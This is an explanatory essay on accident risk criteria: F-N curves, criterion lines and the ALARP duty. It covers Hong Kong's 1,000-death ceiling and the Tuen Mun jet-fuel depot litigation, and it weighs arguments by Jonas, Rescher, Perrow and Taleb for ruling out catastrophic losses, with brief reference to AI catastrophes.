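# Accident criteria with a maximum death toll, and what they imply for AI catastrophes

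## How accident criteria limit deaths, and what a ceiling adds

An accident criterion is a rule for deciding whether an activity that could kill members of the public is safe enough to go ahead. Regulators apply such rules to chemical plants, gas stores, dams and flood defences. Under most criteria, the more people an accident could kill, the rarer it has to be. A few also set a maximum number of deaths. The best-known is Hong Kong's guideline for hazardous installations, which sets the maximum at 1,000. An installation that could kill more people than that fails even if such an accident would be very rare. How to interpret the maximum matters little for most gas depots but a good deal for artificial intelligence, where some of the accidents under discussion could kill millions or billions of people.

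Limits of this kind apply to a population as a whole. Regulators usually set a separate limit on any one person's yearly chance of death, and an activity can meet one limit but not the other. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives the example of a car with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of killing someone through a technical fault. A thousand such cars would cause 0.01 deaths a year on average. Ten million would cause 100, and the public may well object, even though the risk to each driver is the same.

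### The F-N curve

Risk to a population depends on how often accidents happen and how many people they kill, and a single average hides both. Engineers therefore draw an F-N curve, which plots the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people against N. Both axes are logarithmic, with each step ten times the last, so accidents that kill one person and accidents that kill ten thousand fit on the same graph.

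Analysts calculate F from a quantitative risk assessment, which lists the possible accidents at a site and estimates the frequency and death toll of each. For a given N, they add up the frequencies of all the listed accidents that kill at least N people. TU Delft's *Risk Curve* does this for a system with two accidents, one that kills 10 people with a probability of 0.01 per year and one that kills 100 with a probability of 0.001 per year. The resulting curve descends in steps. It stays at 0.011 up to N = 10, because both accidents kill at least 10 people. It then drops to 0.001, because only the larger accident kills more than 10, and falls to zero beyond N = 100.

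On ordinary axes, the area under the staircase equals the expected deaths, the sum of frequency times deaths over all accidents. Here that is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 deaths per year. The two accidents contribute equally, but the curve, unlike the average, shows that one is a small disaster about once a century and the other a large one about once a millennium.

### Criterion lines

An F-N curve describes a risk without judging it. For the judgement, a regulator draws a criterion line on the same graph, which the installation's curve must not cross. Its usual form is

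F(N) = C / N^a

where F(N) is now the highest permitted frequency of accidents with N or more deaths. The constant C sets the height of the line: it is the permitted frequency at N = 1. The exponent a sets how fast the permitted frequency falls as deaths rise. On logarithmic axes the formula becomes log F = log C − a log N, a straight line with a slope of −a. At slope −1, ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer, and frequency times deaths comes to the same number, C, all along the line. TU Delft calls this risk neutral. At slope −2, ten times the deaths must be a hundred times rarer. The usual argument for the steeper line is that the public minds one explosion with 1,000 deaths more than 1,000 separate accidents with one death each.

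The choice of slope has large effects. The Dutch line for industrial installations has C = 0.001 and a slope of −2. Britain has one official point but no official line. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) proposed treating an accident with 50 or more deaths as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn manual for inspectors of major hazard sites, assumed a slope of −1 through that point, which makes C equal to 0.01. This line allows a frequency ten times higher than the Dutch line at one death, and ten thousand times higher at 1,000 deaths (1 in 100,000 per year against 1 in a billion). The same manual mentions research that questioned building an aversion to large accidents into the mathematics, and tells inspectors to use expected deaths.

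No calculation yields the right value of C. HSE based its point on the industrial complex at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risks ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements and a discussion in Parliament. *Risk criteria* (2017), a guide by the industrial safety adviser DNV, says the numbers are an organisation's own judgement, which technical advice can guide but not determine.

A curve fails if it rises above the line at any N, however low it is elsewhere. Andrew Evans and N. Verlander objected to this in 1997, and Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, restate the argument with a small example. One system kills 10 people once in ten years, and another kills 100 once in a hundred years. Each touches the line 1/N, so each is just tolerable. If they are assessed together, their allowances add up to 2/N. The joint curve never rises above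 55 per cent of that line, so two systems that have no margin separately have a large one when combined. Evans and Verlander wanted regulators to minimise expected harm instead. Their objection applies to any criterion line, with or without a maximum death toll.

### Three regions and the duty in the middle

Many criteria use two lines to divide the graph into three regions. Risk above the upper line is unacceptable, and HSE would rule out the activity whatever its benefits, unless the operator can modify it or there are exceptional reasons to keep it. Risk below the lower line is acceptable, and regulators do not usually ask for further reductions. The area between the lines is the ALARP region, where an operator may run the risk only after making it "as low as reasonably practicable".

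"Reasonably practicable" has a legal meaning in Britain. In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal told owners to weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. An owner may stop only where these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. This is more demanding than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, since a measure can cost more than it is worth and still be compulsory. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* says that spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not. There is no formula for the cases in between. The withdrawn HSE manual mentions a suggestion that costs might be as much as ten times the benefits, with the higher multiples for risks near the upper line.

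### An installation with three accidents

In this example, the upper line is 0.001/N and an installation has three possible accidents. The first kills 10 people and has a frequency of 10,000 per billion years (10⁻⁵ per year). The second kills 200 and has a frequency of 1,000 per billion years (10⁻⁶ per year). The third kills 1,500 and has a frequency of 5 per billion years (5 × 10⁻⁹ per year).

| Deaths N | Accidents that kill at least N | Cumulative frequency F, per billion years | Upper line 0.001/N, per billion years |
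|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | all three | 10,000 + 1,000 + 5 = 11,005 | 100,000 at N = 10 |
| 11 to 200 | second and third | 1,000 + 5 = 1,005 | 5,000 at N = 200 |
| 201 to 1,500 | third only | 5 | 667 at N = 1,500 |

Each step of the curve is flat while the sloping line keeps falling, so only the right-hand end of each step needs checking. The curve is at 11 per cent of the line at 10 deaths, 20 per cent at 200 and less than 1 per cent at 1,500. It stays below the line throughout, so the installation is not unacceptable on this test.

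With a ceiling of 1,000 deaths, the criterion line drops vertically at that point to a frequency of 1 in a billion per year. To the right of 1,000 deaths, the installation's curve is at 5 in a billion per year, so it crosses the vertical line and the installation fails. To pass, the operator would have to make the third accident at least five times rarer, or bring its toll down to the ceiling by storing less of the dangerous substance or keeping it further from people.

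The ceiling is a reason to refuse the site because of an accident that is trivial by every other test. If the lower line is a hundred times below the upper one, as the HSE manual assumed, the first two steps of the staircase fall in the ALARP region. The third, at 5 per billion years, is below the lower line of 6.7 and would count as acceptable if the lines continued past the ceiling. It also accounts for only about 2 per cent of the installation's expected deaths, 0.0000075 a year out of roughly 0.0003. At the manual's 2008 figure of £1.65 million for each death avoided, and with costs at ten times benefits, the ALARP duty would require spending about £120 a year to remove it, counting lives alone.

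### Slope, ceiling and floor

A ceiling differs from a steeper slope, which expresses a strong dislike of large accidents. TU Delft lists the slope and the cut-offs as separate parts of a criterion, and the same installation shows why. Against the Dutch line, 0.001/N², it fails at all three steps, narrowly at 10 deaths, by a factor of 40 at 200 and by a factor of 11 at 1,500. The largest excess is now at 200 deaths, where the ceiling does not apply. A steep slope requires large accidents to be much rarer than small ones, but it allows an accident of any size if the frequency is low enough. Above a vertical ceiling, no frequency is low enough, and a rarer accident is no better than a more frequent one unless another part of the criterion makes it so.

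Hong Kong's criteria include a horizontal line that sets a minimum frequency. Accidents below this floor are treated as not credible and left out of the assessment. This helps the operator, because an installation can't fail on account of an excluded accident. The floor also makes a ceiling on deaths workable. An inventive assessor can nearly always describe some chain of coincidences that would kill more than 1,000 people, and without a floor that would be enough to refuse almost any large installation near a city.

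The Hong Kong Planning Department's guideline combines a ceiling on deaths with a frequency floor. Its vertical line at 1,000 deaths stops at 1 in a billion per year, so Hong Kong treats accidents with more than 1,000 deaths as intolerable only above that frequency. In *A Three-Decade Review of Risk Management Efforts in Hong Kong*, Hung and Lee (2020), officials of the city's Environmental Protection Department, state that the cut-off does not mean "never", and that they regard such an accident as "effectively non-credible" below 1 in a billion per year. They apply the floor to the cumulative frequency on the F-N curve, which adds up the variants of an accident, so an operator gains nothing by splitting one accident into ten rarer variants.

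For the largest and rarest accidents, Hong Kong's criterion is more lenient than the Dutch one, even though it has a ceiling on deaths. Hong Kong's vertical line ends at 1,000 deaths and a frequency of 1 in a billion per year. The Dutch line passes through the same point but keeps falling, and at 10,000 deaths it permits only 1 in 100 billion per year. A 10,000-death accident with a frequency of 1 in 2 billion per year would exceed the Dutch limit by a factor of 50, but it would be left out of a Hong Kong assessment because it is rarer than 1 in a billion.

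### Three views of what lies past the ceiling

There are three ways to read the part of the graph to the right of the ceiling. On the first reading, prohibition, an activity that could cause more deaths than the ceiling must not proceed, however unlikely that outcome is. On the second, the extended line, the line continues at the same slope past the ceiling and gives a permitted frequency for any death toll, however large. On the third, the undefined region, the criterion does not apply past its end point, and someone has to decide separately on other grounds.

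A single official document supports more than one of these views. HSE writes that society regards some risks as unacceptable because the consequences are too extreme "however small the likelihood", a position close to prohibition. It also warns that its criteria for multiple deaths apply directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, which is close to the third view.

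The disagreement has limited practical importance for a chemical store. A gas cloud can kill only the people within its reach, so accidents past the ceiling usually exceed it by a modest factor. The operator can also move the store to a remote site, and Hung and Lee explain that the cut-off serves mainly to keep hazardous installations away from dense housing. A hazard with worldwide reach has no remote site to move to. If it could kill billions, the possible tolls past the ceiling span nearly seven orders of magnitude, and the three views lead to very different results: outright refusal, a permitted frequency of about once in 8 trillion years on the line used above, or no answer.

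The floor also matters much more at that scale. Ignoring a 1,500-death accident with a frequency just under 1 in a billion per year leaves out about 0.0000015 expected deaths a year, which is negligible. Ignoring an accident that kills all eight billion people, at the same frequency, leaves out about eight expected deaths a year, while the sloping line allows only 0.001 expected deaths a year for any single accident, whatever its size.

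## Hong Kong's ceiling of 1,000 deaths

Hong Kong adopted a ceiling because many of its people lived very close to stores of gas, oil and chlorine. Most of the territory is hills, country parks and reservoirs, and only about a quarter is built up. Hung and Lee give the 2019 population density as 6,880 people per square kilometre, which comes to about 27,500 per square kilometre of built-up land. At that density, a circle with a radius of about 110 metres holds 1,000 people, so even an accident that affected a small area could kill that many.

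### Tsing Yi and the interim guideline

The problem became political on Tsing Yi, an island on the western side of the harbour where oil depots and tanks of liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) stood near housing. The island had a hazard study in 1982 and a reassessment in April 1989. In July 1989 a member of the Legislative Council asked whether the government had carried out the first study's recommendations and what it would do about the second (Hong Kong Legislative Council, 1989). According to the Council's record of the answer, Mobil, which had an LPG terminal on the island, had taken one 300-tonne gas tank out of service, improved the fire protection of the others and trained its workers in safe operation. The government had finished a ring road in 1984 so that emergency vehicles could get round the island.

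These measures left the depots where they were. In February 1989 the Secretary for Lands and Works told the Hong Kong Legislative Council that the government intended to move oil depots from the north-east of the island to the far side of a mountain ridge "when the opportunity arises". Residents of the Mayfair Garden housing estate were protesting at the time, and Council member Peter Wong asked whether the opportunity would be "a full-blown explosion". By July the government had plans to move three depots. It also told the Council that consultants had endorsed its ban on hazardous installations east of the ridge, and that it would preserve the ridge as a natural barrier.

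A committee of officials without statutory powers had coordinated this work since December 1986. The Secretary told the Hong Kong Legislative Council that a statutory committee would have needed complicated legislation, and that action was needed first. The committee oversees potentially hazardous installations, Hong Kong's term for sites that store more than a set quantity of a dangerous substance. The Hong Kong Planning Department's *Miscellaneous Planning Standards and Guidelines* (2025) sets the thresholds at 25 tonnes for LPG, 10 tonnes for chlorine and 10,000 tonnes for petrol, and includes explosives depots of any size.

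The committee needed a standard for how close was too close, and in 1990 the government adopted an interim one. *The Environment*, a chapter of that year's government yearbook, describes a "risk aversion" approach under which larger accidents have to be rarer. Any sloping criterion line requires this, but the interim graph also had the ceiling, allowing accidents with 1,000 deaths no more than once in a billion years. It divided risks into acceptable and unacceptable, with no ALARP region, and applied only to new installations, extensions of old ones and new construction nearby. The 1993 version, still in force, added the ALARP region and also covers existing installations.

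### The graph in force since 1993

The text of the guideline gives numbers only for the vertical cut-off. The two sloping lines appear in the official figure, from which one can read these coordinates:

| Part of the graph | Upper end | Lower end |
|---|---|---|
| Upper sloping line | 1 death, 1 in 1,000 per year | 1,000 deaths, 1 in 1 million per year |
| Lower sloping line | 1 death, 1 in 100,000 per year | 1,000 deaths, 1 in 100 million per year |
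| Vertical cut-off | 1,000 deaths, 1 in 1 million per year | 1,000 deaths, 1 in 1 billion per year |

Both sloping lines have a slope of −1. In the notation used earlier they are 0.001/N and 0.00001/N, with the ALARP region between them.

At the ceiling, the maximum permitted frequency falls by a factor of a thousand, from about once in a million years to once in a billion years. The ALARP region also ends there. At frequencies between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion per year, the vertical line separates acceptable risks directly from unacceptable ones. For example, an installation whose only serious accident has a frequency of 5 in a billion per year needs no further safety measures if the accident would kill 900 people, but fails the criterion if it would kill 1,100.

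An operator with an unacceptable risk usually has to reduce it regardless of the cost or give up the activity. For accidents above the 1,000-death ceiling, the operator therefore can't refuse to reduce the risk on the grounds that the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

The government has given two reasons for the cut-off. The planning guideline says that it is meant to avoid disasters with more than 1,000 deaths. Hung and Lee connect it with the city's dense population, which led the government to pay special attention to accidents with very large consequences. Neither reason explains why the cut-off is 1,000 and not 500 or 2,000. The city's later criteria for landslides treat the region beyond 1,000 deaths differently.

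### Keeping stores and crowds apart

The ceiling restricts builders as well as operators. Suppose a gas store has one possible serious accident, which would kill 800 people and has a frequency of 100 per billion years. The upper line allows 1,250 per billion years at 800 deaths, so the store is in the ALARP region. A developer then builds a block of flats next door, and the same accident would now kill 1,100. Nothing at the store has changed, but its accident is now a hundred times more frequent than the ceiling allows. Without the ceiling, the accident would still be well below the upper line, which would allow 909 per billion years at 1,100 deaths (0.001/N).

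Planners therefore have to control the land around a store as well as the store itself. Each hazardous installation has a consultation zone, which can extend up to a kilometre for existing sites. Anyone proposing a development that would bring more people to live or work there must submit it to the committee, which does not normally approve large developments. Explosives depots also have a safety zone where no one may live or gather.

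Three documents support each decision. A hazard assessment estimates the frequency and death toll of each accident. A planning study covers the people who live nearby now or may live there later. An action plan then lists the changes needed, such as rezoning land, halting a public housing project, clearing squatters, reducing the quantity in store or moving the tanks to another part of the site. For new installations, officials look for sites in remote and sparsely populated areas and monitor proposals to build near them.

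There are limits to what this can achieve in a crowded city. In zones that have not yet had a hazard assessment, the planning guideline's interim rules forbid increases in population unless refusal would deprive a private owner of development rights. Those cases have to wait for the assessment. If an existing installation cannot meet the guideline, the committee considers ways to reduce the risk, but the guideline does not require the site to close.

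### What was moved, and how many people were at risk

The clearest case of removal is the government's explosives depot. It stood on Stonecutters Island, close to the urban area, until a new depot opened in 1997 at Kau Shat Wan on Lantau Island. The new site cannot be reached by land, and the explosives are stored in caverns with blast walls so that an explosion in one cavern does not set off the next. The government also had oil depots relocated.

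Chlorine was harder to move, because waterworks used it to disinfect drinking water and stored it on site. The waterworks installed systems to contain and absorb leaks. Some have since started using ozone and biological filters, so they need less chlorine. The government has also planned to make chlorine on site by passing an electric current through brine, so that the works could use the gas as it was produced and would not have to store or transport drums of it.

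Hung and Lee measure the results by the number of people whose yearly chance of being killed by a hazardous installation was above 1 in 100,000. This is Hong Kong's limit for individual risk, and about a tenth of the average risk of dying in a traffic accident, according to the planning guideline. The number fell from about 83,000 in 1987 to about 1,500 in 1995. It rose to about 8,000 around 1998 and 1999, when a growing population used more water and the waterworks used more chlorine. It fell to zero in 2000, after raw water quality improved and the waterworks improved the way they handled disinfection.

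This is a large improvement, but it is weak evidence that installations stay within the ceiling. The figures are for people whose individual risk is above a limit, and an installation can meet that limit and still exceed the ceiling. For example, an accident at a large gas store could be capable of killing 2,000 people even if each person's chance of death was far below 1 in 100,000.

The timing also makes it hard to attribute the fall to the ceiling. The count begins in 1987, three years before the interim guideline and six years before the guideline covered existing installations. The plan to move the Tsing Yi depots also predates the ceiling. The fall reflects the whole programme of relocations, leak controls and planning restrictions, and nobody has separated out the ceiling's effect. Doing so would require knowing which installations failed the guideline only because of possible accidents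 with more than 1,000 deaths, and what their owners did about it.

### The aviation fuel depot

The most detailed examination of the graph came from a dispute over a jet fuel depot that Hong Kong's Airport Authority wanted to build at Tuen Mun, in the west of the territory. The depot would have four tanks at first and up to twelve later, each holding 35,000 cubic metres. The site was next to a steel mill run by Shiu Wing Steel, where workers handled extremely hot metal. The company feared that a tank might burst and release all its fuel at once. A wave of fuel could go over the bund, the wall built to contain spills, and catch fire in the mill.

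The depot did not count as a potentially hazardous installation, so the committee's system did not cover it. It still needed a permit under the Environmental Impact Assessment Ordinance, which came into operation in 1998. The Hong Kong Environmental Protection Department's *Technical Memorandum on Environmental Impact Assessment Process*, issued under the ordinance, requires a hazard assessment where risk to life is a key issue. It uses the same graph, which made an administrative guideline part of a statutory procedure.

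The authority's assessment looked at why tanks had burst elsewhere and gave a reason each cause would not arise at Tuen Mun. Rapid changes of temperature can make steel brittle, but Hong Kong does not have them. Quality control would prevent defective welds. The ground was reclaimed from the sea, but it had had years to settle. The assessment concluded that only an aircraft crash could release more than a tenth of a tank's contents, and the site was not near the flight path. In April 2002 officials agreed that a total loss was not credible, and the assessment calculated risks only for a loss of 10 per cent. The Director of Environmental Protection approved the assessment in August and issued the permit later that month.

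There were published estimates of how often tanks fail in this way. In a report for the Airport Authority, the consultancy AEA Technology accepted a range from 2 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 per tank per year. For twelve tanks, that is 2.4 to 120 failures per million years. If every failure killed 300 people, roughly the mill's workforce, the upper line would be at 3.3 failures per million years. The low estimate would be just inside the ALARP region, and the high estimate would be 36 times the limit. Assuming 300 deaths per failure exaggerates the risk, since many failures would not send burning fuel into the mill, but no one could tell by how much without a calculation.

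*Shiu Wing Steel Limited v Director of Environmental Protection* (2006), the judgment of the Hong Kong Court of Final Appeal, describes what each of the three courts that heard the case decided. In the Court of First Instance, Mr Justice Burrell found in 2003 that the assessment had identified the total-loss scenario but did not have to quantify it. The assessment only had to quantify the scenarios that the Director thought needed quantifying.

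In 2005 a majority of the Court of Appeal reached the same result for a different reason. It accepted that an assessment must quantify every scenario it identifies, but held that a burst tank did not count as identified, because nobody predicted or expected one at this depot. The judges discussed an attack by Martians as an example of something that assessors need not consider. Mr Justice Stone, who dissented, thought a burst tank was "a far cry" from a Martian attack. Such failures had happened elsewhere, and possible causes at Tuen Mun included sabotage, lightning and subsidence.

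The Court of Final Appeal sided with the company on 17 July 2006. The Director had instructed the Airport Authority to identify "all hazardous scenarios" that might cause deaths, carry out a quantitative risk assessment and compare the results with the graph. The court held that these requirements had an objective meaning, whatever the Director believed, and that the Director had no power to approve a report that did not meet them.

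The authority had ruled out each cause it could think of and inferred that the accident would not happen. But tanks had failed before for reasons that nobody had foreseen, and the court thought it "at odds with human experience" to assume that this would never happen at Tuen Mun. In the court's view, assessors should start from the frequency of accidents at similar depots and adjust it for the features of the new one. A good design might justify a much lower frequency, but the assessment still had to include one.

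The court also rejected the Environmental Protection Department's defence that there was no need to quantify risks that good engineering had made very small. An assessor cannot know that a risk is in the acceptable region before estimating both its frequency and its death toll. Nobody had estimated how many people would die in the mill. The court therefore gave no weight to an official's statement that a calculation would have made no difference.

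The court's reasoning drew on the ceiling, even though an accident at the depot would probably not have killed 1,000 people. The court used the lower end of the vertical line to show how rare an accident the graph covers, saying that 1,000 deaths would be unacceptable even at 1 in a billion per year. Nobody "expects" an accident that rare, so an assessment limited to expected accidents could not provide the information the graph requires. The argument would have worked without a ceiling, because the lower sloping line goes down to 1 in 100 million per year. But the figure of 1 in a billion comes from the ceiling, and it later became the working standard.

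The court quashed both the approval and the permit. The Airport Authority had warned that delay could force the airport to ration fuel, but the judges found the evidence unconvincing. They said that if new calculations revealed an unacceptable risk to life, any delay needed to remove it would have to be accepted.

### From judgement to a number

According to Hung and Lee, after 2006 assessors could no longer leave out an accident just because they thought it unlikely. They must consider every accident unless they find that its frequency is below the floor of 1 in a billion per year.

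Under the new practice, "not credible" is the result of an estimate, which the public and other experts can dispute, rather than an engineer's opinion about causes, reached at a meeting, as it was in 2002. The judgment did not settle whether anyone can show that an accident is as rare as 1 in a billion per year.

The Airport Authority submitted a second assessment for the same site in 2007. The South China Morning Post's *Consultant insists risk from aviation fuel tanks acceptable* reports that the assessment considered six possible causes of a total loss: brittle failure, defective welds, an internal explosion, an earthquake, sabotage or terrorism, and an aircraft crash. All except terrorism and aircraft crashes had occurred overseas. The consultant still concluded that the risk was acceptable, because each cause was improbable or the tanks' design would deal with it.

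Workers at the mill were not reassured. They said that about 300 people worked there, 56 metres from the proposed site, and their spokesman, Ho Ping-kei, rejected the idea that any threat to personal safety could be acceptable. His objection applies to all risk criteria, including those with a ceiling. A limit of 1,000 deaths also does little to protect 300 people, who could all die in an accident well below the limit.

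The government did not think it could move the depot. In *Finding new fuel-tank site not feasible* (2007), an official news report, the Secretary for Economic Development and Labour, Stephen Ip, says the search began in 1991 and covered more than ten sites, and that choosing another now might affect the city's air services. The Director approved the new assessment, and *Fuel facility environment permit granted* (2007) reports the new permit on 30 May, with conditions. The litigation had produced a calculation and new conditions, but the depot went ahead next to the mill.

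Recent assessments follow the sequence the court required. *Sha Tin Water Treatment Works*, from 2022, covers a compound that stores LPG. The assessors collect data on the site and its surroundings, identify a "credible" set of accidents and estimate the frequency of each one that could kill. They express the results as individual and societal risk, compare these with the graph and look for practicable and cost-effective ways to reduce them. Assessors still use the word "credible" from the old practice, but since the judgment they have needed a frequency to back it up.

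The graph also applies to quite small sites. A filling station that sells LPG needs a quantitative risk assessment to show that it meets the guideline. It must also generally be at least 55 metres from high-rise homes, schools and hospitals, and at least 15 metres from shops, factories and low-density housing. The Hong Kong Government's *GN for Hydrogen Installations* (2024) refers to the same guidelines.

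### How strict the ceiling is

An operator near high-rise flats can object that the ceiling holds it to a stricter standard solely because of how many people live nearby. A tower with 40 floors, eight flats to a floor and three people to a flat houses 960 people. If two such towers are within reach of a gas store, its worst accident could kill more than 1,000 people, and the operator then has to show that the frequency of such an accident is below 1 in a billion per year. If the same store were beside low-rise housing, the operator might only have to show a frequency below 1 in a million per year.

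In a briefing note on the fuel depot, which the Hong Kong Court of Final Appeal quotes, the Director said that the 1,000-death limit was a response to population density and called the guideline "the most stringent" in the world. But the Dutch line of 0.001/N² is stricter, both for the largest and rarest accidents and for smaller ones. Hong Kong's upper line permits ten times the Dutch frequency at 10 deaths and a hundred times at 100 deaths.

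The officials also answered that the guidelines are not rigid standards. In the early 1990s, officials at the Environmental Protection Department described them as a way to focus decisions and to ensure that anyone who wanted to go against them got approval from someone suitably senior. On this account, the ceiling determines who must make the decision, and the government can still accept a risk beyond it. This fits the committee's administrative system, in which developments with special merits can apply for special approval.

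The environmental ordinance allows less freedom. In the fuel depot case, the Director's lawyers argued that the technical memorandum was a guide, not a command. The court accepted the distinction but held that an official may not depart from such a guide without cogent reasons, and the Director had offered none. The developer of a project where an accident could kill more than 1,000 people could still try to supply such reasons. The fuel depot was not a test of this, because the second assessment found its risk acceptable.

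## The view that some losses must be ruled out however unlikely they are

In Hong Kong, officials can accept a risk beyond the 1,000-death ceiling if they have strong enough reasons. Supporters of prohibition think some losses are so large that neither a low probability nor a large benefit can justify risking them. They disagree about how large such a loss must be, and they give different arguments for the prohibition.

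### Stakes that nobody may put up

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, the philosopher Hans Jonas treats every action as partly a gamble, because nobody fully controls its results. Acting nearly always risks things that belong to other people. A rule against ever doing so would make life impossible, so Jonas asks how much of what belongs to others a person may risk, and for what purpose.

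Jonas argues that nobody may risk everything other people have, least of all their lives, for personal gain. A political leader may risk the existence of a whole nation, for example by going to war, but only to avert a terrible future, not to win a splendid one, because people can live without the highest good but not with the greatest evil. Jonas thinks the great gambles of technology fail this test because they are meant to improve on what people already have.

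Jonas argues that even saving a nation does not justify a gamble with humanity as a whole. A leader who risks a nation knows that people and a living world will remain if the gamble fails. The leader can also presume that the nation consents, whereas nobody can presume that future generations consent to never existing. For Jonas, even their consent would not justify the gamble, because he believes that humanity has an unconditional duty to exist. His rule, as quoted in English in *Technology Philosophy and Faith* (Claremont Review of Books), is that "the existence or essence of man as a whole" must never be staked in a gamble. The word "essence" extends the rule to a future in which people survive but lose what makes them human.

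Probability has almost no role in this argument, which holds that the mere possibility of such a loss is unacceptable, whatever the possible gain. For the gravest dangers, Jonas treats what is doubtful but possible as if it were certain, reversing Descartes, who treated whatever he could doubt as if it were false. *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* (Bertrand Guillaume, 2019) contrasts this with the precautionary principle in law, under which governments take provisional measures and adjust them as the science improves. Jonas did not expect science to remove the uncertainty.

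Jonas's argument gives little support to a ceiling of 1,000 deaths, because his absolute ban covers only gambles with the existence of humanity. He permits some terrible gambles with smaller stakes, and he leaves the question of how far a person may endanger others to case-by-case judgement.

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in *Risk* (1983), argues for ruling out some losses however unlikely they are, without assuming that humanity has a duty to exist. People who weigh risks in the ordinary way accept a loss a million times worse if it is a million times less likely. Rescher denies that lower odds can offset the severity of a catastrophe in this way. On his view, a sensible person refuses to risk health or freedom to save a single hair, without working out what odds would make it worthwhile.

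One difficulty is that people seem to make such trades all the time. Someone who drives across town to save a few pounds accepts a small chance of death for a small gain. Rescher can answer that people treat very small probabilities as effectively zero, which he thinks is reasonable. But then the ban applies only above some minimum probability, and which risks it rules out depends heavily on where that minimum lies.

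### Systems that nobody can make safe

The sociologist Charles Perrow reached a similar conclusion by studying accidents. His *Normal Accidents* (1984) deals with systems that are both interactively complex, meaning that separate failures can combine in ways nobody expected, and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part quickly affects the others. Ohio University's *Book Review* explains the argument through the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Within 13 seconds, two cooling pumps stopped, the emergency pumps started but their valves had been left closed by maintenance workers, and a relief valve stuck open. A light on the control panel indicated that the relief valve had closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it.

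Backup equipment does not solve the problem, because each backup is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. Better organisation does not solve it either, because operators need freedom to respond to surprises while tight coupling requires central control, and a plant cannot fully have both. Perrow concluded that accidents in such systems are inevitable. If so, a society that wants to avoid the worst losses has to consider how much harm an accident could do. He recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons, and accepting or restricting technologies with less potential for catastrophe. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, he wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that some complex systems are "just too dangerous to exist".

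Perrow allowed that normal accidents could be rare even though they were inevitable, and an accident that is bound to happen once in ten million years is a weak reason to close a plant. So his case against nuclear power also rests on how little anyone knew about their frequency. At the time of Three Mile Island, the industry had about 500 reactor-years of experience, but fewer than 35 with reactors the size of the one that failed. He also believed that there were tolerable substitutes, such as solar power.

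Perrow's idea of a catastrophe is much closer to Hong Kong's than to Jonas's. He applies it to any enterprise that could kill hundreds of people at once, or shorten or cripple the lives of thousands or millions more.

### The ruin argument

A mathematical argument for prohibition starts with a gambler who loses everything and cannot bet again. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) calls such a loss ruin. Other losses leave a chance to recover and learn, but ruin prevents any later gains. For humanity, ruin means extinction or a similarly permanent collapse.

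Suppose that a gamble carries a chance p of ruin. The chance of surviving it once is 1 − p. If the gambles are independent, the chance of surviving n of them is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of ruin at some point is

1 − (1 − p)^n

When n times p is small, this probability is roughly n times p. As n grows without limit, it approaches 1 for any p above zero.

| Number of gambles | Chance of ruin if p is 1 in 10,000 | Chance of ruin if p is 1 in a million |
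|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 1.0% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% | 4.9% |

If each gamble carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin, ruin becomes more likely than not after about 6,900 gambles. Someone who approved the first gamble and judged each one separately would approve them all, since the risk is the same each time. This is a serious problem for any criterion that regulators apply to one installation at a time. If 50 companies each take 20 such gambles, the 1,000 gambles together carry a nearly 10 per cent chance of ruin, although no company exceeded 1 in 10,000 in any one gamble.

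Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat total ruin as if it were inevitable whenever there is a genuine risk of it. The formula alone does not justify this, because it assumes that p stays the same and that the gambling never stops. If each gamble is half as risky as the one before, the total chance of ruin never exceeds twice the risk of the first gamble, or 1 in 5,000 in this example. A society could also decide to accept a total risk of 1 per cent and stop after about 100 gambles at 1 in 10,000. The arithmetic is a good reason to limit the sum of these risks, but justifying a complete ban requires a further premise.

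That premise is that ruin is infinitely bad. The paper measures harm by how much is destroyed and for how long, so extinction, which lasts forever, is an infinite harm. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh any chance of extinction. But then a 1 in 10 chance of extinction has the same expected harm as a 1 in a billion chance, and the calculation gives no reason to prefer the smaller one. Almost everyone would prefer the smaller chance, which suggests that infinite harm poorly describes what people object to.

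Taleb and colleagues apply the ban only to harm that could spread through the whole world. They argue that it covers genetically modified crops, which can breed with wild plants and spread beyond control. They would leave small amounts of nuclear power to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because the damage would be local and engineers have studied it at length. Perrow would have abandoned nuclear power. Both oppose gambling with catastrophe, but Perrow sets the limit at hundreds of deaths, while Taleb and colleagues set it close to the collapse of the whole system.

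### Zero and nearly zero

Statements of the view often run together two rules that have different effects. Let N be the number of deaths an activity causes in a year and L the ceiling. The zero rule is

P(N ≥ L) = 0

and the near-zero rule is

P(N ≥ L) ≤ e

where e is a very small number. Jonas's position is close to the zero rule. Hong Kong's vertical line is a near-zero rule with L at about 1,000 deaths and e at 1 in a billion per year.

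Suppose one type of gas store holds too little gas to reach 1,000 people. A larger type could kill more than 1,000, but its safety systems keep the chance at 0.5 in a billion per year. The zero rule permits the small store and forbids the large one. With Hong Kong's value of e, the near-zero rule permits both. If a company builds 20 of the large stores, their combined chance is about 10 in a billion per year, ten times the limit, even though each store meets the limit on its own. Twenty of the small stores still have a combined chance of zero. The near-zero rule therefore requires a decision, unnecessary under the zero rule, about which risks to add together, such as those from all the stores in a city or from all the years they operate.

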